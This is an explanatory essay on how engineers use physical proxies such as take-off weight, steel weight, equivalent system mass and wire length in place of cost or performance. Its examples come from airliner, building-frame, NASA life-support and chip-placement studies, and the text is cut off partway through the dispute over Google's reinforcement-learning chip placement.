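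Someone who optimizes for a physical quantity still has to choose which one, and physics doesn't determine the choice. Wells gives more attention to take-off weight than to the other four objectives, partly because engineers often use it as an indicator of life-cycle cost. That reason is economic, even though the program contains no prices.

Wells mainly wanted to know whether external supports would improve the wing. He compared a low wing, a high wing, a high wing with a strut, and a truss-braced wing, which has a strut and a smaller member joining the strut to the wing. When each aircraft was optimized for take-off weight, the low-wing design weighed 154,100 pounds, the high-wing 163,200, the strut-braced 161,700 and the truss-braced 166,100. (Wells ranks the high wing ahead of the strut-braced one in his conclusion, but his results show the reverse.) The truss made the wing lighter, as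 its inventors intended, by 3,200 pounds compared with the low wing. But the aircraft needed almost 10,000 pounds more fuel for the trip, which more than cancelled the saving.

Wells concludes that the low wing is the best choice with current technology, although lightweight materials might change that. He didn't calculate what any of the aircraft would cost, but he notes that the truss adds parts and probably complexity. Those would raise its cost, so the low wing may well be the better choice on both weight and cost. If the truss had come out slightly lighter, he couldn't have judged from take-off weight alone whether the extra parts were worth it.

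### The price of a slow aircraft

Johnson and Wells both fixed the cruise speed in advance. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of take-off weight, which is that it does not account for time. Proesmans and Vos (2022), in *Airplane Design Optimization for Minimal Global Warming Impact*, let the optimizer choose the speed and altitude of an airliner similar to the Airbus A320. They minimized fuel, operating cost and climate impact in separate runs.

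| Objective | Maximum take-off mass | Cruise speed | Time for a 1,000-nautical-mile trip | Operating cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest operating cost | 68.2 t | Mach 0.75 | 3.49 hours | 0% |
| Lowest fuel | 68.5 t | Mach 0.71 | 3.62 hours | 2.6% |
| Lowest climate effect | 66.9 t | Mach 0.60 | 3.95 hours | 8.2% |

The lightest of the three aircraft is the most expensive to operate. It flies low and slowly to avoid contrails and reduce the effect of nitrogen oxides, and at Mach 0.60 it can use a straight, thick wing, which saves structural weight. But airlines pay crews and mechanics by the hour. A slower aircraft also makes fewer trips a year, so the fleet would need about 13% more of them, and the operating-cost figure doesn't include building those. (The paper's conclusion gives the cost increase as 6.9%, but its fleet totals imply about 8%.)

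None of these designs was optimized for weight, so the comparison doesn't show how slowly a weight-optimized airliner would fly. But it suggests that take-off weight works as well as it does as a proxy for cost in airliner design partly because engineers specify the speed first, knowing that time costs money.

Some designers still optimize physical quantities first and calculate costs afterward. *A Sequential Framework for Urban Drone Delivery* (2026) chooses the drone with the lowest take-off mass, sets its cruise speed for the longest range, and then uses that speed to calculate costs. This sequence would miss a faster drone with a bigger battery, even if that drone could make enough extra deliveries to pay for itself.

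Minimizing weight can also leave a design choice open. *Future Pathways for eVTOLs* (Janning, Armanini and Fasel, 2024) optimized a four-passenger electric air taxi for profit, operating cost, emissions and a combined score, with battery charging rate as one of the design choices. The most profitable design charged quickly and flew often, which could shorten the battery's life by 85%. The design with the lowest environmental impact cut emissions from energy and batteries by more than half compared with the most profitable one, but had longer trips and earned less. In the paper's equations, the battery's mass depends on the energy needed for the trip plus a reserve, not on the charging rate, so minimizing mass would not favor one charging rate over another.

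A car example in *codesign-mcdp* (2026), which describes a software library for design problems, is more favourable to weight as a proxy for cost. The lightest of its twelve compact-car designs, a 930 kg petrol car, is also the cheapest at $17,447, although it uses the most energy, 47.8 kilowatt-hours per 100 km. A designer minimizing energy use would instead choose a long-range electric car that uses 14.8 kilowatt-hours per 100 km but is the heaviest, at 1,788 kg, and has nearly the highest cost.

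### Steel frames

Buildings are a cleaner test because engineers can count the labour separately instead of inferring it from weight. In *A Genetic Algorithm for Design of Moment-Resisting Steel Frames*, Kripakaran, Hall and Gupta studied a real five-storey, five-bay frame at one end of a commercial building. Its beams meet its columns at 50 points, and each connection can be rigid or hinged. Rigid connections reduce the bending in the beams, so the frame needs less steel, but workers have to weld them on site. In North Carolina, where the team worked, a rigid connection cost about $900 and a tonne of steel about $600.

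The lightest frame they found has rigid connections at all 50 points and contains about 20 tonnes of steel. The cheapest has only 10 rigid connections and about 31 tonnes. At the North Carolina prices, the costs are:

| | Lightest frame | Cheapest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | $12,000 | $18,600 |
| Rigid connections | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $57,000 | $27,600 |

The lightest frame costs about twice as much as the cheapest. (A table in the paper gives a slightly lower total for the lightest frame, about $53,000, which would be 1.9 times the cost of the cheapest.) Every connection in the lightest frame is rigid, which Kripakaran and colleagues say engineers normally assumed for such frames. They also say that most earlier research on optimizing these frames minimized the weight of steel.

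The team repeated the calculation with the cost of a rigid connection set between that of 1 and 2 tonnes of steel. Across that range, the best number of connections fell only from 12 to 10, so a designer could get most of the saving with a rough estimate of what a connection costs. The design was expensive because its objective left out connections altogether.

Sawada, Shimizu and colleagues (2008), in *Seismic Design of Steel Frames Considering Structural Weight and Fabrication Cost*, found the same conflict in a taller building designed to Japanese earthquake rules. The lightest of their three frames used many different sizes of beam and column, each close to what its position required. The heaviest used few sizes, which made the connections simpler. Using questionnaires and one company's records, they estimated that the lightest frame took the longest to make. It was the cheapest only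 if an hour of labour, including overheads, cost less than about 20 kg of steel, or about $12 at a steel price of $600 a tonne.

The gap is much larger than in Johnson's airliners, but the two results aren't directly comparable. A lighter building frame saves no fuel, so there is less reason for it to be cheaper in the long run. Kripakaran and colleagues also price each connection, whereas Johnson's airframe equations have no separate term for the labour of joining parts. Including that labour in her study might raise the penalty for minimizing weight above 1%, though it would probably stay far below 100%.

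Kripakaran and colleagues also looked for alternatives to the cheapest frame with 12 rigid connections. In their calculations, that frame failed when the wind load rose 95% above the design value. An alternative with the connections in different places cost 1% more and held until the load rose 117%. The cost objective didn't account for the extra strength because the design rules didn't require it and nobody had put a price on it.

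## What happened when NASA compared life support systems by mass instead of cost?

NASA's life support engineers have compared equipment in kilograms since the Apollo era. Their measure, equivalent system mass, converts the volume, electricity and cooling that a machine needs into kilograms and adds them to the machine's own mass. It works well for trade-offs inside one spacecraft, and NASA engineers were still using it in 2025. But it leaves out development costs and doesn't change when launch prices fall. Jones, a systems engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued in 2003 that life-cycle cost was a better measure, and he has criticized equivalent system mass ever since.

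### Turning kilowatts into kilograms

A life support system cleans the air, recycles water, makes oxygen and deals with waste. Suppose two machines do the same job, but one is lighter and the other needs less electricity. To compare them, engineers charge each machine for its share of the spacecraft:

$$\mathrm{ESM} = M + V f_V + P f_P + C f_C$$

*M* is the mass of the equipment with its spares and supplies, *V* is the pressurized volume it takes up, *P* is the power it draws, and *C* is the heat the cooling system must remove. Each *f* is a conversion factor, in kilograms per cubic metre or per kilowatt.

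Engineers calculate the factors from the spacecraft's own hardware. For volume, they divide the mass of the cabin's structure by the space it encloses, so a steel module has a higher factor than an inflatable one. For power, they take the mass of the power plant, add an allowance for any cabin space it occupies, and divide by its output. They treat the cooling system the same way. These factors are exchange constants, but engineers can base them on measurements, such as the mass of a solar array, instead of opinion. According to Jones's history of the measure, that was part of its appeal. Alan Drysdale of Boeing, who did much to develop the measure, wrote in 1997 that he converted everything to mass to avoid subjective weightings.

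Suppose system A has a mass of 100 kg and needs 1 kW, while system B has a mass of 160 kg and needs 0.2 kW. If the power plant weighs 100 kg per kilowatt, the totals are 200 kg for A and 180 kg for B, so B is lighter. At 50 kg per kilowatt, they are 150 kg for A and 170 kg for B, so A is lighter. The order switches at 75 kg per kilowatt.

Power sources fall on both sides of that figure. Slides from Redwire Space (2026), citing NASA's reference values, list one nuclear option for Mars at 54 kg per kilowatt and another at 409. Solar panels fall in between, at 149 without energy storage and 228 with it. An engineer needs to know where the electricity will come from to say which of the two systems is better.

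The power plant needs cooling and the cooling system needs power, so analysts must decide where to count the shared mass. Each factor is also an average over a whole plant. Adding one small machine doesn't increase the plant's mass if there is spare capacity, but may require another solar array if the plant is full.

### An astronaut's hour

The measure at first included only physical quantities. A 1970 study by United Aircraft used an "equivalent weight" that covered equipment, supplies, spares, power and heat removal. In 1992 Drysdale and his co-authors added the crew's working time, and in 1998 NASA's Advanced Life Support programme adopted the expanded version.

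Including crew time made sense because a machine that needs constant attention takes astronauts away from the exploration they were sent to do. But no piece of hardware supplies astronaut hours the way a power plant supplies kilowatts, so there is no obvious mass to divide by the hours.

Levri, Vaccari and Drysdale (2000), in *Theory and Application of the Equivalent System Mass Metric*, got round this by imagining a bigger mission. If life support takes up half of the crew's working time, NASA would have to send two crews and two life support systems to get the same amount of useful work, so the mass doubles. If it takes three-quarters of their time, the mass quadruples. In general,

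$$\mathrm{ESM} = E\,\frac{T}{T-t}$$

where *E* is the equivalent mass without crew time, *T* is the crew's total working time, and *t* is the part they spend on life support. NASA analysts also used a simpler method, which divides *E* by *T* to get a fixed number of kilograms per hour. For a system with an equivalent mass of 1,000 kg, the two methods give:

| Working time spent on life support | Bigger-mission method | Fixed rate per hour |
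|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 kg | 1,100 kg |
| 50% | 2,000 kg | 1,500 kg |
| 75% | 4,000 kg | 1,750 kg |

The two methods give similar results only when maintenance is light, but the answer matters most when it is heavy. Jones objects to both because mission planners fix the crew size in advance and can't send a fraction of an astronaut, so the kilograms added for maintenance will never be launched. Analysts also disagree about which mass to divide. Some use the mass of the life support system alone, and others use the whole launch mass, which might be three times as large.

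Jones's strongest objection is that crew time isn't always scarce. Astronauts exploring the surface of Mars have more to do than they can finish, but on the months-long trip there they may have time to spare. Jones says analysts shouldn't count otherwise idle hours against a system. The value of an hour therefore depends on what else the astronaut could do with it, which analysts can't determine from the mass of part of the spacecraft.

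Drysdale's definition also included a category for anything else that analysts could express as mass. Jones found no examples in the papers he reviewed, and NASA's analysts dropped the category in a 2002 teleconference.

### A programme managed in kilograms

NASA used equivalent mass to report progress as well as to choose between machines. Each year the life support programme divided the equivalent mass of a system built with International Space Station technology by that of a system built with the best new technology. A score of 2 meant the new technology needed half the equivalent mass. *The Advanced Life Support Research and Technology Development Metric* (Hanford, Yeh and Brown, 2003) sets out the calculation for the 2002 fiscal year.

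*Managing to the Metric* (Drysdale, 2003) describes a plan to triple the score by 2014 and so reduce the cost of keeping people alive in space. Drysdale listed the station's life support items as a Mars mission would need them, sorted them by how much each added to the total, and looked for ways to shrink the largest. This showed where development would help most, but not how to achieve it.

The case for using kilograms as a substitute for money rested on the assumption that delivering space equipment cost much more than buying it. Drysdale argued in 1998 that analysts could therefore ignore the equipment's price, to a first approximation. In a 1995 paper, he had also left out research and manufacturing costs because they were hard to estimate.

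Advocates of equivalent system mass acknowledged its limits. In *Clarifying Objectives and Results of Equivalent System Mass Analyses*, Levri and Drysdale (2003) describe it as a measure of transport cost for comparing options that already meet all the requirements. They compare it to buying a car, where a shopper can reduce most considerations to a cost per passenger mile but has to judge safety and looks separately. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the conversion factors, that analysts shouldn't compare an early prototype with flight-ready equipment, and that a 1% difference in mission cost hardly matters.

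They put more weight on effects elsewhere in the spacecraft. Suppose a crew could plant 20 square metres of either salad or potatoes. The potatoes may provide more food energy and oxygen and remove more carbon dioxide, so the crew could bring less packaged food and smaller air equipment. To compare the crops properly, analysts have to resize the food supply and air equipment for each one. The comparison still won't show which crop the astronauts would rather eat, and Levri and Drysdale say analysts should discuss such differences separately.

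Jones was one of the nine people who wrote NASA's instructions for using the method, *Advanced Life Support Equivalent System Mass Guidelines Document* (Levri, Fisher and colleagues, 2003).

### What launch mass leaves out

In the same year, Jones argued that launch was often too small a part of total cost to justify the measure. The International Space Station cost $30–40 billion to design, develop and test, but only $3–4 billion to launch. He estimated that launch made up about 15% of the total cost of a ten-year mission to Earth orbit, and development and operations about 40% each. The station's designers selected its life support equipment without using equivalent mass, relying more on technical maturity, since proven technology usually costs less to develop.

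Launch cost matters more on a trip to the Moon or Mars, because most of what leaves the ground is rocket and propellant. Even there, Jones estimated that launch and delivery made up 38% of the cost of a five-year mission, development 37%, operations 20%, and early studies the rest.

The cost of delivering a kilogram also depends on where it is going. Jones estimated that landing 1 kg on the Moon or Mars requires about 20 kg in low Earth orbit, and taking 1 kg to Mars orbit and back requires about 50 kg. At the Space Shuttle's price of $25,000 per kilogram, launching a 180 kg machine and everything needed to deliver it would cost about $90 million for a landing on the Moon or Mars and $225 million for a round trip to Mars orbit. Its equivalent mass would be 180 kg in both cases. Jones credits his colleague John Fisher, another author of the guidelines, with pointing this out first. Analysts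 can avoid the problem by comparing only equipment that travels to the same place in the same way, but a planetary mission has to divide its equipment between several places.

The third objection is that the mass of a machine isn't fixed. If engineers spend the full $600,000 that a 4 kg version of Jones's pump could justify, the pump costs $150,000 per kilogram to develop, more than the $100,000 per kilogram it costs to ship. High delivery costs lead engineers to spend more on developing lighter machines, so Drysdale's assumption that delivery costs more than everything else can fail even on the most expensive routes.

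This makes it hard to compare machines with stored supplies. Engineers can make a prototype water recycler lighter, but they can't make stored water lighter. An early comparison by mass may therefore overestimate the recycler's disadvantage, although leaving out its development cost favors the recycler.

Jones considered early estimates of both equivalent mass and life-cycle cost accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and he didn't claim that the cost estimates were more reliable. He thought using equivalent mass was much better than ignoring a machine's effect on the rest of the spacecraft.

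In *Equivalent Mass (EM), Life Cycle Mass (LCM), and Mass (M) Metrics Compared*, Jones (2004) compared equivalent mass with plain mass and a new measure that included life-cycle cost. The three measures usually ranked technologies alike, so he suggested using plain mass for a first ranking. This gives some support for using mass instead of cost, but the new measure's costs came from a model based on mass, so it was likely to agree with the other two.

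### When launches became cheaper

The fall in launch prices since then is a good test of a fixed physical target. Jones (2021), in *The Effective Use of Metrics in Space Life Support System Trade-Offs*, says that launch costs had recently dropped by a factor of 20 or more. Suppose a crew can either recycle its water or bring all of it from Earth. The masses and the development cost here are invented, and the lower launch price is a twentieth of the Shuttle's:

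| | Water recycler | Stored water |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent mass | 1,000 kg | 6,000 kg |
| Cost before launch | $100 million | almost nothing |
| Total cost at $25,000 per kg launched | $125 million | $150 million |
| Total cost at $1,250 per kg launched | $101 million | $7.5 million |

The recycler is cheaper than the alternative at the old launch price and about 13 times as expensive at the new one. The two options cost the same at $20,000 per kilogram. An engineer who minimizes equivalent mass will choose the recycler at any launch price, just as the designer who minimized the bracket's mass chose aluminium whatever the machine shops charged.

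The choice of pump also depends on the shipping cost. If shipping cost $5,000 per kilogram instead of $100,000, the 4 kg version would still save 6 kg, but it would be worth buying only for less than about $31,000.

In *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*, Jones (2019) complains that NASA's life support designers still assume they will recycle, when cheaper launches would let them supply oxygen and water directly at lower cost and risk. His advice changed as launches became cheaper. In 2003 he wanted the life support programme to put much more effort into reducing mass, but by 2019 he thought it should have put less into mass and more into cost and risk.

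The change also affects planetary missions. In his 2003 estimate, launch accounted for $500,000 of the roughly $1.36 million cost of each kilogram delivered. If launch cost one-twentieth as much and nothing else changed, launch and delivery would fall from 38% of the total to about 4%. Development cost should also fall, because much of it pays for reducing weight.

Jones's most serious charge, made in 2021, is that equivalent system mass and an older goal of recycling as much material as possible had misguided technology selection for more than 20 years and "adversely affected the expenditure of 100's of millions of dollars." This is one critic's judgement, and he doesn't break down the figure. He had already applied Goodhart's law to both measures in *Don't Trust a Management Metric, Especially in Life Support* (Jones, 2014), where he argued that researchers had solved the wrong problems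 when they should have made systems reliable and easy to operate.

He also calls the misuse of metrics a symptom of misguided research. In practice, he says, researchers start with technologies they want to develop, managers want larger programmes, and both adopt metrics that help make their case. If he's right, the measure itself may not have caused the problem, and switching to life-cycle cost might not have changed much, since people can also adjust a cost estimate to favour their project.

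### Space trash in 2025

NASA engineers have kept the measure but dropped its most disputed part. Ewert, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trash or Treasure?*, used it to compare ways of handling waste on the Moon and on the way to Mars. Their formula includes mass, volume, power and cooling but not crew time, as Jones had recommended in 2003. (Redwire's 2026 slides still include crew time.) They used these conversion factors:

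| | Volume, kg per m³ | Power, kg per kW | Cooling, kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar surface habitat | 17.6 | 70.3 | 95.0 |
| Pressurized rover | 60.6 | 116 | 128 |
| Mars transit habitat | 17.9 | 68.5 | 88.1 |

They compared each technology with having the crew squash the trash by hand. A negative figure means that it saves mass:

| | Surface habitat, ten 30-day missions | Rover, ten 30-day missions | Moon, 365 days | Mars round trip, 850 days |
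|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactor that recovers water | −40 kg | +8 kg | −246 kg | +19 kg |
| Plasma reactor | −184 kg | −117 kg | −977 kg | −249 kg |
| Gasifier | +54 kg | +124 kg | −340 kg | −289 kg |
| Unit that roasts human waste | −60 kg | −55 kg | −320 kg | −169 kg |

The compactor is worth bringing to the surface habitat but not to the rover. The trash, the crew's needs and the machine are the same in both places, so the results differ only because of the conversion factors, as in the example of systems A and B, but here with real hardware. However, the differences of 40 kg and 8 kg mean little, because hand compaction comes to about 1,500 kg in either place and the method is only roughly accurate.

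The measure works best in the Mars column. On the Moon, astronauts lose water whenever they go outside, so each litre a machine recovers saves NASA from sending another. On the way to Mars, the crew's packaged food supplies more water than the ship loses, and recovering more would only add mass for the engines to push. Ewert and colleagues therefore credit the machines for recovered water on the Moon but not on the trip to Mars. A price would also reflect how scarce water is, but here the engineers could work out the scarcity from the flow of water through the ship. Extra mass also requires more propellant on that trip, whatever a launch costs.

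Plants did less well in the comparison. A greenhouse large enough to grow 68% of the crew's food has a mass of 4,384 kg and needs almost 27 kW each of power and cooling. Converted to mass using the surface habitat's factors, the power and cooling add about 4,400 kg, which doubles the total. The best version, which included the plasma reactor, took four years to beat bringing the food from Earth. With the reactor, a smaller garden providing 7% of the diet did slightly better than no garden, though some of that gain came from the reactor.

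The waste machines also fit Jones's finding that plain mass gives much the same ranking. The roasting unit has a mass of 22 kg, the plasma reactor 31 kg and the gasifier 90 kg. Including the mass equivalents of their volume, power and cooling in the surface habitat raises the totals to about 41, 194 and 200 kg. The order stays the same, but the gap between the reactor and the gasifier shrinks from 59 kg to 6 kg, so plain mass would have greatly overstated the reactor's advantage.

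Engineers in the field still compare designs by mass. At a July conference, Chen and Rangel (2026) presented a plan to study whether a spacecraft's life support and propulsion should share resources, based on how much mass sharing would save or add. Such comparisons can work well when the options cost about the same to develop.

The 2025 waste study doesn't meet that condition. The plasma reactor did best in three of the four cases, but its developers had tested it only on a laboratory bench, while the gasifier's developers had built a full-scale test stand. Ewert and colleagues acknowledge the difference in maturity, but their formula has no term for the cost of turning a bench experiment into a machine a crew can depend on. They also left out spare parts for all the machines, so a machine's score doesn't depend on how often it breaks down.

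## How do chip designers trade power, performance and area?

Unlike NASA's life support engineers, who convert everything to kilograms, chip designers usually keep three quantities separate: the power a chip draws, its performance (mostly how fast it runs) and the area of silicon it covers. Engineers call these PPA. Area is a good guide to manufacturing cost when two chips come from the same process, but moving to a newer process can make a chip both smaller and more expensive. Many of the programs that arrange a chip's parts minimize an estimate of wire length instead of optimizing PPA directly. This estimate gives some indication of the finished chip's power but very little of its speed.

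### What a design program searches for

A busy chip spends much of its power on charging and discharging its wires and transistors as they switch:

$$P = \alpha\,C\,V^{2} f$$

*C* is the total capacitance, which measures how much charge the wires and transistors hold at a given voltage. *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and *α* is the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. Transistors also leak some current when they aren't switching, which adds to the total power consumption.

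Suppose a chip has a capacitance of 100 nanofarads, a tenth of which charges in each cycle. At 1 volt and 1 gigahertz, it draws 10 watts. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a designer who cuts the voltage by 10% may have to slow the clock by about 10% as well. Power then falls to 7.3 watts, and a job that took 1 second and 10 joules now takes 1.11 seconds and 8.1 joules.

Performance depends on timing. At each tick of the clock, signals leave one set of storage cells and must reach the next set before the following tick. The time to spare is called slack. If the clock ticks every nanosecond, a signal that needs 0.9 nanoseconds has a slack of 0.1, and one that needs 1.2 has a slack of −0.2, so the chip can't run at that speed. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measures. Worst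 negative slack is the shortfall on the slowest path, and total negative slack is the sum of the shortfalls on all the paths that fail.

Designers often fix the clock rate and the maximum area in advance, much as Johnson fixed the cruise speed of her airliners. The program then has to solve a problem of this form:

$$\min_x P(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{for every path } i, \qquad A(x) \le A_{\max}$$

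Here *x* stands for all the design choices, *sᵢ* is the slack on path *i*, and *A* is the area. There are too many choices to search at once, so the program works in stages. Logic synthesis turns a written description of the circuit into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Floorplanning and placement give each part a position, starting with the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The program then builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and after that it routes the wires.

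The program can calculate power and timing accurately only after routing. If a path is too slow, it can use larger gates, which drive signals faster but take up more area and power. It can also insert buffers, small amplifiers that break up a long wire. Where a path is faster than necessary, it can shrink the gates to save power.

Whoever fixes the clock rate decides in advance what speed is worth. A layout that could run 5% faster gets no credit for the extra speed, and one that is 1% too slow fails, even if buyers would hardly notice the difference.

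### How much energy is speed worth?

To compare chips that run at different speeds, engineers often multiply the energy a task uses by the time it takes. This is the energy–delay product, and a lower value is better. Some square the delay to give speed more weight. The general form is *E* × *Dⁿ*, and the choice of *n* can decide which chip wins:

| Measure | Chip A (10 joules, 2.0 seconds) | Chip B (16 joules, 1.5 seconds) |
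|---|---|---|
| Energy alone (*n* = 0) | 10 | 16 |
| Energy × delay (*n* = 1) | 20 | 24 |
| Energy × delay² (*n* = 2) | 40 | 36 |

Chip A is better when *n* is below about 1.6, and chip B is better when it is above that. For small changes, the score stays the same if a design uses *n*% more energy to save 1% of the time. Designers would want a low *n* for a sensor that has to run for years on one battery and a high *n* for a chip used in high-speed trading.

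There is a physical argument for *n* = 2. Over a limited range of voltages, energy *E* is roughly proportional to *V*² and delay *D* to 1/*V*, so *E* × *D*² stays about the same when the voltage changes. The measure can therefore compare two circuits fairly even if they run at different voltages, but it can't help anyone choose the voltage. With *n* = 1 the lowest voltage in that range always scores best, and with *n* = 3 the highest does.

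Choosing the voltage takes prices. Suppose electricity costs *p* per joule and the use of the machine costs *r* per second, so that a job costs *pE* + *rD*. Saving 1% of the time is worth 0.01*rD*, and using *n*% more energy costs 0.01*npE*. These balance when

$$n = \frac{rD}{pE}$$

So *n* should be the cost of the machine's time divided by the cost of its electricity. If the price of electricity doubles, *n* should halve for the same design, though nothing about the circuit has changed. (Anyone who knows the exponent can run the formula backwards and learn something about the two prices.)

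A weighted sum of power, delay and area also requires someone to choose the weights. *POET* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite circuit descriptions, criticizes earlier systems because their weighted scores could prioritize saving power only if someone tuned the weights by hand.

### From square millimetres to dollars

Each chip that a manufacturer cuts from a wafer is called a die. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

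$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Some of the remaining dies will have defects. If defects land at random with an average density of *D₀* per unit of area, and a single defect ruins a die, the fraction that work, called the yield, is

$$Y = e^{-D_0 A}$$

The cost of a working die is the price of the wafer divided by *N* × *Y*. Suppose that an older process costs $10,000 per wafer and leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and a newer one costs $20,000 and leaves 0.2. These figures are illustrative, and both wafers are 300 mm across:

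| | Older process | Newer process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² die | $17.27 | $38.17 |
| 60 mm² die | $9.72 | $20.65 |

Within each column, the smaller die is cheaper. Its cost falls by slightly more than its area, because a smaller die is also less likely to contain a defect. But to shrink a whole chip by 40%, a company usually has to move to the newer process, which raises the cost of each working die from $17.27 to $20.65. The new wafer holds 1,092 dies instead of 640, and about 969 of them work instead of 579, but the wafer costs twice as much. The smaller chip would be cheaper only if the new wafer cost less than about $16,700.

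Area can be a poor guide to cost even within one process. A single 600 mm² die on the newer process has a yield of 30% and costs about $740. Four 150 mm² dies have the same total area, but their yield is 74% and they cost about $260 together. A designer who splits the chip into four therefore has nearly $480 to spend on joining the pieces. The formula exaggerates the difference somewhat, since real defects tend to cluster and manufacturers can often switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. The four pieces would also need extra area for circuits to communicate with each other.

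MarketBeat's *TSMC's Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing Power* describes advanced packaging, which connects several dies on one base, as the real bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. It reports that Nvidia has secured about 60% of the added packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027. A smaller company could therefore halve its chip's silicon area and still be unable to get the chip assembled.

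According to the investment site MarketBeat, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charges roughly $30,000 for a wafer on its 2-nanometre process, 50% more than for the 3-nanometre generation, which implies about $20,000 for the older wafer. MarketBeat's figure is probably an estimate. If it is right, a chip's area has to shrink by about a third for the chip to cost the same on the newer process, assuming similar yields.

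The prices are also rising. Maruccia's *TSMC is hiking prices on its most advanced manufacturing nodes* reported that analysts expected the price of the 2-nanometre process to rise every year for four years, starting in January 2026. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC plans to charge 5–10% more from the start of 2027, and might add another 10–15% for orders beyond a customer's original projection. A company that underestimated its sales could therefore pay about a quarter more for the same die. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese design firms had begun to receive notices of price increases.

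For decades designers could mostly leave cost out of PPA (power, performance and area) because a smaller chip was usually a cheaper one. New processes fitted more transistors into each square millimetre, and wafer prices rose more slowly than density. As wafers became more expensive, partly because the newest ones need lithography machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, engineers added cost to the acronym, making it PPAC. Considering cost separately matters most when choosing a process or deciding whether to split a chip. After that choice, the wafer price is the same for every layout, so area is again a reasonable substitute for cost.

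### Wire length in place of PPA

An optimizer can't easily use even the physical quantities in PPA. According to *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021), industry-standard tools take several hours to evaluate one layout, while a program that learns by trial and error needs thousands of examples. So researchers give the program a score it can calculate quickly. That paper's score has this form:

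$$R = -\,\text{wire length} - \lambda \times \text{congestion}$$

Longer wires add more capacitance, so they use more power and slow signals down. Congestion measures how many wires would have to pass through the same part of the chip. The weight *λ* sets how much extra wire is worth accepting to reduce congestion.

Even the wire length is an estimate, because nobody has routed the wires yet. The usual estimate is the half-perimeter wire length. For each group of pins that must connect, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all, then adds its width and height. If three pins are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. For two or three pins, this equals the shortest possible length using horizontal and vertical wires. Larger groups may need more wire than the estimate, and any wire may need a detour around a crowded area.

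The two parts of the score conflict. In an experiment in *MaskPlace* (2022), lowering the permitted congestion increased the estimated wire length. Below a certain limit, the program could hardly find an acceptable layout, because the connections need some wire wherever the blocks go.

Wang and colleagues tested how well this works by running six placement programs on circuits with macros, then taking every layout through the remaining stages with OpenROAD, a free set of chip-design tools. The table gives the average results relative to OpenROAD's own placer, which scores 1.00. Lower is better in every column.

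| Placer | Early estimate, macros only | Final wire length | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

WireMask-EA had the best early estimate, 35% below OpenROAD's, but its finished chips had 10% more wire. AutoDMP was the only one of the six with shorter final wires than OpenROAD, and its timing was the worst. MaskPlace had by far the worst estimate and the longest wires, but the best total slack. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven placers, including OpenROAD, the placer with the lower estimate had the worse total slack.

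Recent programs often score only the wires between macros, because they can do that before placing anything else. Wang and colleagues found that this score correlates only weakly with the final wire length. The half-perimeter estimate for the whole chip correlates very strongly with it. But final wire length correlates only weakly with timing slack, so even a perfect estimate of it would be a poor predictor of speed.

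One of their circuits, a processor core called Ariane, shows why. AutoDMP's layout had 17% less wire than OpenROAD's and used less power and area, but its total negative slack was more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues trace this to the repair stage, where the tools inserted fewer buffers. Using fewer buffers saves area and power but leaves the slow paths slow. MaskPlace's layout, by contrast, had 15% more wire than OpenROAD's but less than half the total negative slack. A chip's speed depends on its slowest paths, but a program that minimizes total wire length can shorten thousands of wires that were already fast enough.

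Better tools might change the results. Wang and colleagues say that OpenROAD's limitations caused some of the errors they ran into, and a commercial program might have repaired more of the slow paths. They suggest giving more weight to wires on critical paths, or training a model to predict power, performance and area from the layout.

### The dispute over Google's layouts

The best-known attempt to automate placement relied on this kind of score. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by a team at Google, describes a program that places macros one at a time and learns from a reward after each complete layout. The team's goal was to improve PPA, but the program used a weighted sum of estimated wire length and congestion as a substitute. The team's 2021 paper in *Nature* on the method, later named AlphaChip, claimed that in under six hours the program produced layouts "superior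 or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, published an assessment that questioned this. Google's Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the group hadn't first trained the program on other chips, which they consider its main advantage. They also objected that the group had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested the program on chips from older manufacturing processes. Other critics had alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. By their account, *Nature* investigated and found little to correct, and it published an addendum in September 2024.

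The San Diego group then repeated the work with most of those objections in mind, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised version accepted by a journal in December 2025). They started from Google's pre-trained model, trained it for twice the suggested number of iterations and added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved the rival method, simulated annealing, which starts from a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the score and some that don't, gradually becoming less likely to keep those that don't. Their version runs 80 copies of the search in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

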